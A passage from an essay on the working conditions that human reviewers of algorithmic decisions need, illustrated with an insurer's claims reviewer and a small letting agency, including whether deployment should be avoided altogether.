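| Authority: the insurer treats her corrections as comments | Enter the correction, and report the fault | Telephone until she reaches someone who can reverse the refusal, and alert the patient's doctor if nobody will |
| Time: she has far too many claims | Check it if she can, and record which files she left unchecked | Deal with it first, and miss the quota |
| Protection: she may lose her job for overriding | Correct it if the likely reprisal is minor, and otherwise report the fault by the safest route | Correct it, whatever the insurer threatens |

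Without authority, the reviewer has no duty to reverse either refusal, and the insurer is responsible for both. But the insurer does not punish her for speaking up, so she has no excuse for staying silent. Borrowing a supervisor's password to approve the drug herself could be justified in an extreme emergency, but it is hard to see it as a duty, because it may be a crime and a pharmacist or hospital can often provide an emergency supply.

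When she lacks time, she has difficulty finding the dangerous refusal among the others. She can reduce the risk by sorting her files by treatment and opening refusals of long-term medicines first. If she works through claims in the order they arrive and never reaches the drug refusal, she bears some blame, since sorting would have taken a minute or two. She would bear none for missing the physiotherapy bill, because it is worth less, the patient can appeal, and she had good reason to leave it until last.

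Without protection from reprisal, the reviewer could still correct both claims. A wrong bill for one session causes the patient expense and annoyance, which do not clearly outweigh the loss of the reviewer's livelihood. They do outweigh a manager's irritation or a few dull assignments, so she should put up with those. If she learns that the system refuses hundreds of such bills a month, she should report the pattern to someone who can fix it, anonymously if necessary.

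If all the conditions are missing, the insurer has an overseer in name only, but she still has to make the telephone call about the drug. For ordinary claims, the most useful thing she can do is state in writing that nobody is checking them.

### Whether the list makes excuses too easy

An insurer might fear that careless reviewers will use the list to claim that they lacked time or felt intimidated, and some will. A missing condition should therefore excuse an error only if it explains that particular error. Lack of time does not explain a letter addressed to the wrong patient, and fear of reprisal does not explain a file that the reviewer never opened, unless she had stopped looking because nobody let corrections stand.

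It is also reasonable to ask whether she raised the problem when she could safely do so. A reviewer who complained in March that she could not check her files has a better defence for an error in June than one who first mentions the quota at her disciplinary hearing. Expecting her to complain would be too strict if she feared punishment for it, so the employer has to provide a safe way to complain before it holds her silence against her.

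When an employer complies with the list, its reviewers also lose an excuse for careless work. If an inspector can confirm that a reviewer had 25 minutes for each file, no agreement target and a manager who accepted her corrections, the reviewer cannot easily blame her conditions for approving everything unread. Wagner similarly concludes that people who have more control should accept more liability. Some careless reviewers will still escape blame at employers that do not comply. This is a drawback of the arrangement, but the employer can remove it by supplying what is missing.

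### Small employers

A letting agency with three employees cannot run an independent appeals panel, but it can do most of the list with little expense or effort. It can write the power to override into a job description in an afternoon, and not setting a conformity target saves work. A formal record adds little because, with so few staff, everyone will know what happened to the person who disagreed with the software.

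Oversight mainly takes staff time. Suppose the agency screens 30 prospective tenants a month and used to spend half an hour on each, or 15 hours in all. If it accepts the software's recommendations at two minutes each, it spends one hour. If an employee checks them properly at 20 minutes each, it spends ten. The agency therefore has time for oversight, even if it says otherwise, but it would save five hours a month instead of 14.

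The EDPS checklist allows lighter arrangements for lower-risk uses. That seems right for software that only decides the order in which the agency answers enquiries, but it is harder to accept for software that rejects people's applications for a home. The agency could use such software to sort applications and make every rejection itself, or pay a trade association to share one reviewer among many members.

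Small firms will find protection from reprisal the hardest of the three to provide, because the owner who might punish an override is often also the only person an employee could complain to. An outside body, such as a labour inspectorate, a tribunal or a union, therefore has to provide the remedy. Careful firms also face a competitive disadvantage, because an agency that pays for ten hours of checking has higher costs than a rival that pays for one. They would therefore benefit from a law that binds their rivals too.

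O'Neill's point about feasible obligations applies to employers as well as overseers, but it does not release the small agency from its duty. The agency took on the duty of oversight by choosing a system that needs it, and it can return to deciding by hand.

### Whether the better remedy is not to deploy

Some critics would go further and advise most employers to make that choice. Green argues that policymakers who trust an algorithm only with a significant number of human overrides should improve it, or stop using it if they cannot. Under a similar rule in the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its operator has properly reduced the risks. On this view, perfecting overseers' working conditions is the wrong use of an employer's effort.

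Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also doubts the value of having a person in the process. He examines the reasons for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He wants the law to foster human agency through other mechanisms rather than focus only on the human in the loop.

These critics are right about several kinds of system. Better working conditions for overseers would not make it acceptable to judge job applicants with software that claims to read emotions, a practice the EDPS would reject outright. Green argues that effective oversight can help an unjust system survive, because the system's defenders can point to the safeguard. An employer should therefore decide whether to use a system at all before designing the overseer's job.

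Under his approach, the insurer should also stop letting the system refuse bills for repeat treatments. He would let an algorithm decide alone, or nearly so, only where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Deciding whether a bill is a duplicate needs little discretion, but the invented system is not trustworthy on repeat treatments. People should therefore make those decisions, with the software helping only where research shows a benefit, and the reviewer should not have to spend years correcting the same fault.

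The case against deployment is weaker for a system that is usually right and whose errors a person can verify. An update can introduce a fault that no test before launch could have found, and the people reading the files are likely to notice it first. People who decide without the system also make errors, and they need the same conditions. If the insurer switched the system off and kept its quota of 40 claims, each reviewer would have about ten minutes per claim, which is still too little to read the notes.
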